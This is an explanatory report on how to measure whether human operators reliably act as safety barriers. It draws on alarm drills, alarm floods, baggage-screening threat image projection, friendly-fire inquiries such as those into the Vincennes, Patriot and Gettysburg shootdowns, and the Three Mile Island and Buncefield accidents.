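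practice factor = (250/N)^0.6 + 0.4 × (N/1,000)²

N is the number of times a year the operator practises the response or carries it out for real. Under ideal conditions, the PFD is about 0.022 with one practice a year and about 0.005 with monthly practice.

Few plants have ideal conditions. Bridges and colleagues consider slight fatigue and poor written procedures normal in the process industry, and the paper's table gives them multipliers of 2 and 20. With one practice a year, those two multipliers alone raise the PFD to 0.88. The method gives no credit for a PFD above 0.1, so a typical plant could not take credit for its operators. The calculation takes about 15 minutes, roughly as long as a drill, and Bridges and colleagues think drilling is probably the better approach.

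### What pooled results can hide

Testing every operator on every alarm in a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms requires 2,600 tests. Bridges estimates that, at ten minutes each, yearly testing would take about 22 hours per operator, or 1 per cent of working time. US nuclear plants already spend more time than this. Federal rules require yearly tests, and one plant allocates 60 hours per operator each year to showing skill in responding to critical alarms. Bridges reports that nuclear operators tested in this way detect, diagnose and respond correctly within ten minutes at least nine times in ten, but does not give the number of tests.

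To save time, Bridges proposes testing a random sample of 131 of the 2,600 combinations and rejecting the claim of 0.1 if operators fail eight or more. The arithmetic is sound for an average failure rate, because if the true rate were 0.1, a sample would have seven or fewer failures less than 5 per cent of the time.

A unit can still have a low average failure rate when one of its operators is dangerous. Suppose 19 of the 20 operators always succeed and the twentieth always fails. The average failure rate is 5 per cent, and the unit would pass this test about two times in three, but the PFD is 1 whenever the twentieth operator is alone on duty. The test could also miss an alarm that nobody can handle if the other 129 are easy.

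Staff at the three plants favoured sampling because operators had responded equally well to every alarm. But with no failures, the results would have looked the same whether or not some operators or alarms were worse than others. The numbers are also too small for comparing shifts. If the 60 Malaysian drills were divided equally among four shifts, each shift would have 15, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.18.

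Pooling also assumes that each drill provides new information. If 20 operators had done all 98 drills, and each either always or never knew what to do, the drills would amount to only 20 independent trials. The upper limit would then be 0.14 instead of 0.03.

### What a drill can find

Some failures of a human barrier are lasting faults, like a seized valve. An operator may never have learned the response, somebody may have locked the valve that the operator must close, or the wrench for it may be missing. Bridges notes that some valves take several people more than an hour to close, even with a wrench. A drill in the plant can reveal all of these faults, so it works like a proof test for this part of the PFD.

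Drills reveal much less about momentary errors, such as overlooking an alarm during a busy night, especially if supervisors announce the drills beforehand. Operators can then reread the procedure and put other work aside. An announced drill can show that a response is possible in the time available, but not how often operators would manage it unprepared.

Drills also improve the operators they test. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) suggests that a plant may need one drill per operator per alarm each year, but may switch to another method, such as expert judgement, after the first year or two. This switch would replace the strongest of the four kinds of validation with the weakest, and operators would lose the practice that may have produced the good results.

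Unlike drills, records of ordinary work cover real tasks under real conditions. Bridges calculated error probabilities from records of 17 start-ups of four process units over six years. Operators made seven recorded errors in 983 steps, or about 0.0071 per step, and four of the seven could have started an accident. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. It also measures how often operators cause problems, not how often they fail to stop them.

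### When alarms arrive faster than anyone can answer

An operator given a drill card has one alarm to deal with, but a plant upset may set off hundreds. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites guidance from the ASM Consortium, an industry group, that people can analyse and react to at most about ten alarms in ten minutes. Companies commonly call a higher rate an alarm flood.

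Alarm floods have contributed to major accidents for decades. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists an excessive number of alarms among the problems in the 1994 accident in Wales. The alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the control room displays gave them no adequate overview of the process.

The CSB's 2024 report on a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, gives detailed figures for an alarm flood at one control desk, normally staffed by one operator.

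| Period in 2022 | Average alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| July, during start-up | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September, the day before the fire | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September, the day of the fire | 254.50 | 68.75% |

In the 12 hours around the accident, the desk received 3,712 alarms. At 6:10 p.m., one of them warned of a high liquid level in a drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces. The alarm was high priority and colour-coded, and the refinery's safety analysis counted the operator's response to it as a safeguard. An operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, after 55 alarms had come in. By 6:20, flammable liquid had overflowed from the drum and reached a furnace.

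In the drills at the three chemical plants, operators took two to seven minutes on average to complete the whole response. At Toledo, seven minutes passed before the operator made the radio call. A faster call might still have failed, because liquid was entering the drum faster than workers could drain it into a closed system. Someone had to recognise where the liquid was coming from and close a valve upstream, and the CSB concluded that the flood of alarms had made this harder.

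A monthly average can hide such a day. If all the other days in September had been like the 19th, the month would have averaged about 18 alarms an hour, well below July's 31. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that the agency told the refinery's new owner to stop relying on a single monthly average. It also told the company to follow Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a reference work on alarm systems, in its guidance on alarm rates after an upset. The company has done so, and CSB reports that the company now measures floods daily as well as monthly. In a separate recommendation on industry performance targets, CSB asked for the number of floods and each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate.

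Alarm load should affect how much credit the operator gets. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013), a conference paper, recommends assuming a PFD no better than 0.5 unless the plant has reviewed which alarms it needs and shown that the alarm system performs acceptably. That would mean a risk reduction factor of at most 2, compared with the usual 10. The paper also calculates that the equipment contributes 0.045 to the PFD if the alarm uses the plant's ordinary control system. To keep the total below 0.1, the operator's failure rate would then have to be below about 0.058, which would take about 50 clean drills to show instead of 30.

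### False weapons in real luggage

Many airports use threat image projection to test baggage screeners continuously without telling them when. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The screener decides whether each bag might contain a prohibited item, and the system records whether the screener caught the inserted image and then gives feedback.

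The method measures misses and makes targets more common, which should counteract the tendency to overlook rare ones. The feedback may also keep screeners motivated, since they hardly ever see a real bomb. Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many images must get more training and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the threat images inserted by the system. Earlier studies reported about 80 and 90 per cent. Across these studies, screeners missed between one image in ten and one in five, even though they knew the system would test them. The airport's measurement is much more precise than one from a few drills because the system showed each stored threat an average of about 376 times in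 a year.

The main objection is that inserted images can look false. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of them. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they found that 34 per cent seemed unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle, while others were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent of those with a bag or suitcase.

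Unrealistic images should be easier to detect, so the 88 per cent probably overstates how well screeners find real weapons. If they caught every unrealistic image, their detection rate for the realistic ones would be about 82 per cent (54 of every 66). Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a false image instead of signs of a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, partly because screeners who do well on inserted images also do better in certification tests. That link supports using the results to compare screeners more than to estimate a PFD for real threats.

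Screeners could also achieve a high detection rate by stopping too many bags. Airports can count the harmless bags they stop, because security staff usually check a suspicious bag by hand and test it for traces of explosive, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

The results apply only while the testing continues. Without the inserted images, targets would become rare again and screeners would get almost no feedback, so they would probably miss more of them.

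### Incident reports from the nuclear weapons complex

Organisations that cannot plant false hazards can still study their incident reports. *Human Error Mitigation Initiative (HEMI)* (Brannon, Wenner and colleagues, 2004) describes such a study, done at Sandia for the Pantex nuclear weapons plant. The researchers read more than 100 reports, concluded that most of the incidents stemmed from procedures, and then classified the procedure-related incidents from 1991 to 2003.

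| Main problem | Share of procedure-related incidents |
|---|---|
| Procedure unclear or incomplete | 55% |
| No procedure or policy | 15% |
| Procedure not enforced | 15% |
| Insufficient training | 11% |
| Procedure too specific to one area or weapon | 2% |
| Conflicting procedures | 2% |

The table can help identify where to look for improvements, but its categories overlap, and another reader might have sorted the reports differently. Brannon and colleagues could not rely on the database's own categories because the people who entered the reports had different expertise, so one might call an event a human error while another might blame the procedure. Other databases in the weapons complex often left out the human part of an incident.

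The reports also cannot give a human error probability, because they do not record how many times technicians did each task correctly. The count of errors may itself be too low, because organisations often report an event only if its outcome is serious enough. This leaves out errors that somebody caught in time, which are the cases that would show a human barrier working.

Before new work begins at Pantex, specialists watch a technician demonstrate the task. Brannon and colleagues found that these demonstrations focused on hazards that would arise if technicians followed the procedure exactly. The room was often so crowded that observers could not see or hear properly. An announced demonstration in front of an audience is also a poor way to learn how people normally do a job.

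These records concern technicians who handle weapons, so they provide no evidence about whether an operator would refuse a mistaken launch.

### Planting false targets in a live weapon system

An air-defence version of threat image projection would occasionally show a crew a simulated friendly aircraft labelled "hostile" and record whether they approved an engagement. The false tracks would have to resemble the classifier's real errors, perhaps by replaying tracks it had mislabelled. Otherwise, crews might recognise the tests because they look artificial, as some screeners do.

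The test would also need correctly labelled simulated missiles, to measure wrongful refusals. Evaluators would have to keep results for each crew as well as the overall average. If a crew saw one mislabelled aircraft a month, it would need two and a half years without an error to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, and its members would probably change during that time.

The danger comes from connecting the test to real launchers. A false image of a gun at an airport can at worst delay passengers, but a false target in an air-defence system could lead to a launch. The system would need an extremely reliable interlock to block the missile whenever the target is imaginary. Suppose a military shows its crews 1,000 mislabelled aircraft and 1,000 imaginary missiles a year. If crews wrongly approve launches against 10 per cent of the aircraft and correctly approve them against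 95 per cent of the missiles, they will give 1,050 launch commands during tests. An interlock with a PFD of 0.001 would fail to block about one launch a year. Reducing that to one launch in 1,000 years would require a PFD of about one in a million, the same as the limit for a fuze's safety system before arming begins.

The interlock could also fail by sticking. If a real missile appeared during a test and the interlock did not release the launchers immediately, the battery would be defenceless. Hardware tests carry a similar risk when a technician bypasses a shutdown valve to test it and forgets to remove the bypass.

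False tracks could also mislead people outside the test. If the battery shared its radar picture, another unit might react to an aircraft that did not exist. The 2018 false alert in Hawaii began when one officer mistook an unannounced drill for a real attack.

An off-duty battery with its launchers disconnected would be much safer to test. But its crew would know that no missile could launch, so the results would have the same weakness as those from a simulator trial.

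## Investigations of air-defence crews that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

Militaries cannot safely test crews on false targets with live launchers, so much of the evidence about how crews behave in combat comes from engagements that went wrong. Investigators can question the crew and sometimes check their memories against recordings.

### Iran Air 655 and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard. The aircraft was approaching the ship near the Strait of Hormuz, and the crew fired two missiles at it because they believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his findings are in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*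 (1988).

The Vincennes used Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type, so the crew had to identify them. They first labelled the Airbus "unknown assumed enemy". Standing instructions in the region applied this label to every track that originated in Iran, according to a less heavily censored copy of Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, later said he would have the instructions corrected.

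The presumption became a definite identification because of an IFF reply. Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes, including Mode III, which any aircraft can use, and Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The Airbus sent a Mode III code throughout its flight. About three minutes after take-off, however, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14.

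The code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected the Airbus on the display as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. But the equipment accepted IFF replies only from a set area, which did not move with the selected track and stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far.

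The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and to aim the other it turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre. Captain Will Rogers first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had permission to fire when it came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. At the aircraft's speed, waiting until it was about ten miles away gave him roughly another minute and a half.

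### What the tapes recorded

The ship's computers recorded the radar and IFF data second by second, so investigators could compare them with the crew's reports.

| | Recorded data | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only | Mode II, matching an F-14 |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending; 7,800 feet around the time of firing |
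| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre | Veering into an attack position |

The reports of a dive came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out the aircraft's position over an internal voice circuit. His console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or given only ranges, which others took for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested instead that, once convinced an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfilment". The tapes do not show which explanation is right. They also do not show what Rogers and his closest advisers were looking at, because investigators could not extract the data from the display system.

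The recordings explained one false memory. A supervisor recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, but it was actually at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

### Checks the crew made and missed

Rogers's large screens could not show altitude, but his main adviser on air threats had a readout in front of him that showed the aircraft's altitude. The adviser passed on the reports of a dive without looking at the readout, and later explained that he had trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable.

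The crew did make some checks. The tactical information coordinator repeated the IFF query after the Mode II report and received only a Mode III reply. This did not rule out a military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. The identification supervisor checked a schedule of commercial flights, but Iran Air 655 had left 27 minutes late. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

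The ship also sent repeated radio warnings, but they did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had nearly collided with another civilian aircraft after following a different US warship's instruction to turn.

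Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, also approved the engagement, on condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first. But he had no usable live data link to the ship, so he relied almost completely on the crew's mistaken report that the target was an F-14.

The frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, had its own radar track of the aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because of its course and the lack of radar signals from it. Two of his crew recalled telling their tactical officer that it was a pilgrim flight, but the officer did not recall hearing this. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, whose crew had more freedom to wait.

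### Would accurate reports have stopped the launch?

The radar had detected the aircraft and tracked it accurately, but the crew misidentified it. Rogers, whose consent was required to fire, wrongly approved the engagement. According to Fogarty, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data.

His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any of the errors had changed the outcome. In his view, an aircraft could attack from 13,000 feet, an attacker could use a civilian IFF code, and nothing had proved that this aircraft was harmless. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every instrument correctly would probably still have fired. The main problem would then be how much proof of innocence the Navy required,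 and the probability of misreading the altitude would be a poor measure of the risk to airliners.

Fogarty recommended letting crews show altitude on the large screens, and he recommended looking for a way to make the IFF query follow the selected track. He also wanted crews to practise telling attackers from airliners, for example by flying some target drones on commercial routes with civilian codes. He recommended that the captain's air-warfare adviser no longer handle radio reports. He did not recommend measuring how often crews would misidentify an airliner. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe objected and the defense secretary had it withdrawn.

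### Patriot: a false label and a track with no missile

The Vincennes crew misreported accurate data, whereas in the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, the system itself misclassified the target. Its software labelled a British Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and later labelled a US Navy F/A-18 a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and the other nine were against real ballistic missiles (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of why the crews had failed.

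Hawley estimates that the crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, whereas the British inquiry put it at one minute. He may be counting from a later point.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes an improvised interlock that was involved in the loss of the F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check of each target before launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

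Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's own seeker detected the F/A-18.

This interlock was weak because the act that released it was also a routine preparation. The intent strong link in a nuclear weapon avoids this problem by responding only to a signal that has no other use. The officer at battalion headquarters either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode, and so gave consent without realising it. A human reliability analysis that began with "the operator decides whether to engage" would have missed this error, because the officer did not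 know there was a decision to make.

### Sixty batteries and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, which is more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. With some 60 Patriot fire units in the region, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board pointed out that with so many observations, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

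The board found three main weaknesses. Military IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had made a serious effort to fix it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically, with operators who had learned to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

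Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were confirmed successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Giving operators more control, as the board recommended, might have saved the two aircraft, but it could also have delayed some of those nine engagements. The board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would give crews evidence that an aircraft was friendly without relying on IFF or taking up decision time.

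Immediately after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively put Patriot out of action, because there is often too little time to ask for permission before engaging a ballistic missile. The units launched no more missiles during the war, and no more ballistic missiles came.

### Hawley's account of how the crews came to fail

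The Army general who requested Hawley's study wanted to know how air-defence units had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the official inquiries, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns back through a chain of earlier decisions:

1. Designers automated tasks without working out what was left for operators to do, or whether people could do it reliably.
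2. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures.
3. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the belief that crews could trust it.
4. Training concentrated on routine drills, and the Army often assigned inexperienced people to key positions.
5. Crews accepted the machine's classifications, as their training had taught them to.

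An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for nuclear war, when commanders would tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart.

This account is less likely to be a product of hindsight because Hawley had written down many of the same concerns in 1992, in a working paper on automation in air defence. He recalls a senior specialist from the Army's inquiry telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The test results also predated the accidents.

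The chain is not quantified, and most of its links were also present during the nine successful engagements, so it cannot show which change would have saved either aircraft or how many shootdowns the Army should have expected. Hawley acknowledges more generally that his profession is very good at predicting the kinds of error people will make but very weak at predicting how many there will be and when.

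Hawley also mentions the Vincennes as an earlier warning of the problems that affected Patriot. In both cases, people were supervising a complex system under pressure, but the remedies could differ. Rogers might have held fire if he had paid more attention to his system's data, whereas the Patriot crews needed a reason to doubt what their system showed.

### What the Army changed

The Army rewrote much of Patriot's software and tried out a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, to give commanders a fuller picture before they fired. It resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser such as the Vincennes, whose crew had misidentified the Airbus. In a 2006 operational test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The crews had not reached the required training standard before the test,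 so it was a poor measure of the new command post's capabilities. The Army's evaluators concluded that current training did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new software.

By 2017, Hawley saw some improvements. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added oversight of engagement decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question a classification. But training was not much longer than before, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in software tests, especially when events departed from the script.

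Hawley had also become less hopeful about relying on a supervisor at all. He considers a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be. He still does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

### The USS Gettysburg fires on its own side

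Just before two in the morning on 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, mistaking them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The pilot and weapons officer of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a press account of the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, Air Force Times reports.

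The ship had two main electronic systems for recognising friendly aircraft, and both were unreliable. Its IFF system had been failing intermittently in several ways. Link 16, the data network on which friendly forces share their positions, had deteriorated over the previous weeks and been down for about three hours that evening. The watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw the jets as unknown contacts and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

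Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that its helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems. Even so, investigators found several pieces of information that should have shown the jets were friendly.

The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the whole carrier group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the ship's captain. A crew that had worked with the group longer might have kept better track of which aircraft were still in the air.

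Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so an officer with only a veto would have had to recognise the mistake and get a cease-fire order through before the ship fired again.

The captain decided to shoot, so requiring human approval for every launch would not have prevented the incident. The crew needed to know that their equipment was faulty, and someone in the room had to be willing to challenge the identification. The investigation found that the captain had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. It called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

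The Navy's accounts of the causes differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser, and cohesion across the group. Its summary does not mention IFF or Link 16, but a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem also affected other ships. Training alone would not have fixed the fault on those ships. The Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

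### IFF failure as a shared cause

IFF contributed to three of the four shootdowns, in different ways.

| Incident | What the crew received | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A military reply, wrongly matched to the airliner | The query area, which had stayed near the airport |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | No reply | The Tornado's IFF equipment |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | No reliable friendly identification | The ship's IFF system |

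A valid transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, because missiles and friendly aircraft with broken transponders both fail to reply. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, a fault in 1 per cent of transponders would produce about 40 silent friendly flights for every missile.

A fault on the ship or battery that queries transponders endangers every friendly aircraft within range, while a broken transponder endangers only the aircraft carrying it. This is why the Gettysburg targeted three jets in quick succession. All three errors followed from the same faulty picture, so treating them as independent would misrepresent the risk.

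The ship's operators also had no reason to compensate for a fault they did not know about. A broken IFF system is like a seized shutdown valve in this respect, and the remedy could be similar. At the start of each watch, operators could query an aircraft they knew to be friendly and treat a missing or mismatched reply as a reason to restrict firing. This check would not have caught a fault in the Tornado's own equipment.

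### Shootdowns in 2026

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, attributes the losses to friendly fire but does not say who fired or which identification step failed.

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was rescued. US Central Command has preliminarily attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*), which would rule out a ship or ground battery as the cause. It is still unclear whether a weapon hit the jet, and Central Command has not explained what the other crew saw or how they identified their target. A full investigation is under way.

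### Why accident files cannot give an error rate

Accident files record the wrong engagements that operators approved, but not those they refused. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which can give very different rates depending on what the two shootdowns are divided by.

| Two shootdowns divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US Patriot units | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | About 1 in 20,000 |
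| 41,000 sorties × 60 fire units | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| Friendly aircraft that the system recommended engaging | Unknown |

Only the last row matters for assessing the operator. If crews received only those two wrong recommendations and acted on both, they failed every time. If they received 200 and refused 198, they failed 1 per cent of the time, which would be lower than the rate normally assumed for a chemical plant. The widely quoted 18 per cent is the share of engagements that were mistaken, not the likelihood that a crew will accept a mistaken classification.

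Correct refusals to fire leave few records because nothing happens afterwards. Hawley knew of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war only from anecdotes. The judgement of the Sides' captain is on record because another ship fired at the same aircraft. Before the Vincennes incident, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges in a month, two of them to commercial aircraft. These statistics don't include how many airliners the crews first mistook for fighters and then correctly left alone.

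The existing records come from people who already knew the outcome. In the F/A-18 case, an Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters because it found that he had enough information after the launch to stop the missile. Hawley considered this hindsight, because information that looks decisive to an inquiry may have been one detail among many at the time. Investigators in 1988 called Rogers's decision prudent, while those who examined the Gettysburg case condemned its captain's, although both men had acted on false information from their crews. The Gettysburg's captain could have learned about the faults beforehand, which may justify the different judgments, but a researcher counting operator errors would still have to decide whether to include both decisions.

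Early accounts can also be wrong about basic facts. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the Iranian airliner had been diving, travelling at more than 500 miles an hour and flying outside its air corridor. The recordings contradicted all three statements. Without such recordings, an investigator might have to rely on what the crew remembered, and might then classify the event as a reasonable response to a diving aircraft.

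These investigation files are better suited to designing tests. A simulator could show crews an IFF reply from the wrong aircraft, or start their shift with an undisclosed equipment fault. Researchers could then count how often crews correctly refused to fire, which accident reports never record.

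## Accidents in plants and vehicles where an operator was the last safeguard

The air-defence crews approved something they should have refused, but operators in plants and automated vehicles more often fail by not stepping in, which is the main danger of a veto role. Investigators have reconstructed three such failures in detail: at an American nuclear plant in 1979, at a British fuel depot in 2005 and in an Uber test car in 2018.

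### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within seconds, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

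A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. An NRC review found that such valves had stuck open three times in about 150 openings at plants from the same manufacturer. At that rate, the light would be right after about 98 per cent of openings, but wrong whenever the valve stuck open.

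Other readings seemed to confirm the mistake. The operators judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. The level was rising, partly because steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. An operator soon turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

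The reactor was running out of water, but the operators were deliberately draining the cooling system, which would have been a sensible response to too much water. The draining contributed to the loss of more than a third of the system's capacity in the first 100 minutes. At the worst point, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

The crew had evidence that the valve was open. The temperature of the pipe below it reached 285°F, and under one procedure 200°F indicated an open valve. But a small leak normally kept the pipe close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. About 100 alarms had also gone off within minutes.

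Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., but accounts differ on who suggested it. The reactor manufacturer's representative recalled asking about the valve in a conference call shortly after six. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the representative or the supervisor suggested it, the correction came from someone who had not spent two hours working from the wrong diagnosis.

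### What changed in the control room

The commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, and found that poor training had left the operators unprepared.

The most direct remedy was to monitor the valve itself. The NRC's *Task II.D* records that the agency called for every operating plant to show the position of its relief and safety valves in the control room. The NRC's *References and Guidance* notes that federal regulations now refer to "direct indication" of that position. Acoustic sensors can provide this by detecting the noise of escaping steam. In tests described in *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*, they picked up 100 to 1,000 times as much noise from an open valve as from a closed one.

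The NRC also required a detailed design review of every commercial control room in the United States, and a console that brings together the most important safety readings. It told manufacturers and plant owners to develop instruments that detect the water level in reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, so that operators would not have to infer it from the pressuriser. But when NRC staff checked the new consoles at 57 reactor units, they found that a large percentage did not meet the requirements, according to the NRC's *Task I.D*.

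The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered another display, which would show when a safety system was out of service. At Three Mile Island, two closed valves had blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for eight minutes, and a maintenance tag covered one of the lights showing that they were closed. The NRC estimated that the display would cost the industry $48.6 million. To estimate the benefit, it assumed that the display would reduce operator errors by an average of about 2 per cent, and it acknowledged that the result depended heavily on this assumption. A reduction of 10 per cent would have made the estimated benefit about five times as large, and the NRC had no measurement to rule out a reduction of that size. It imposed no new requirement.

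### Buncefield: three alarms on one gauge

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had too many alarms, the supervisors at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had none. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the control room screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 6:01, when more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion and the five-day fire injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

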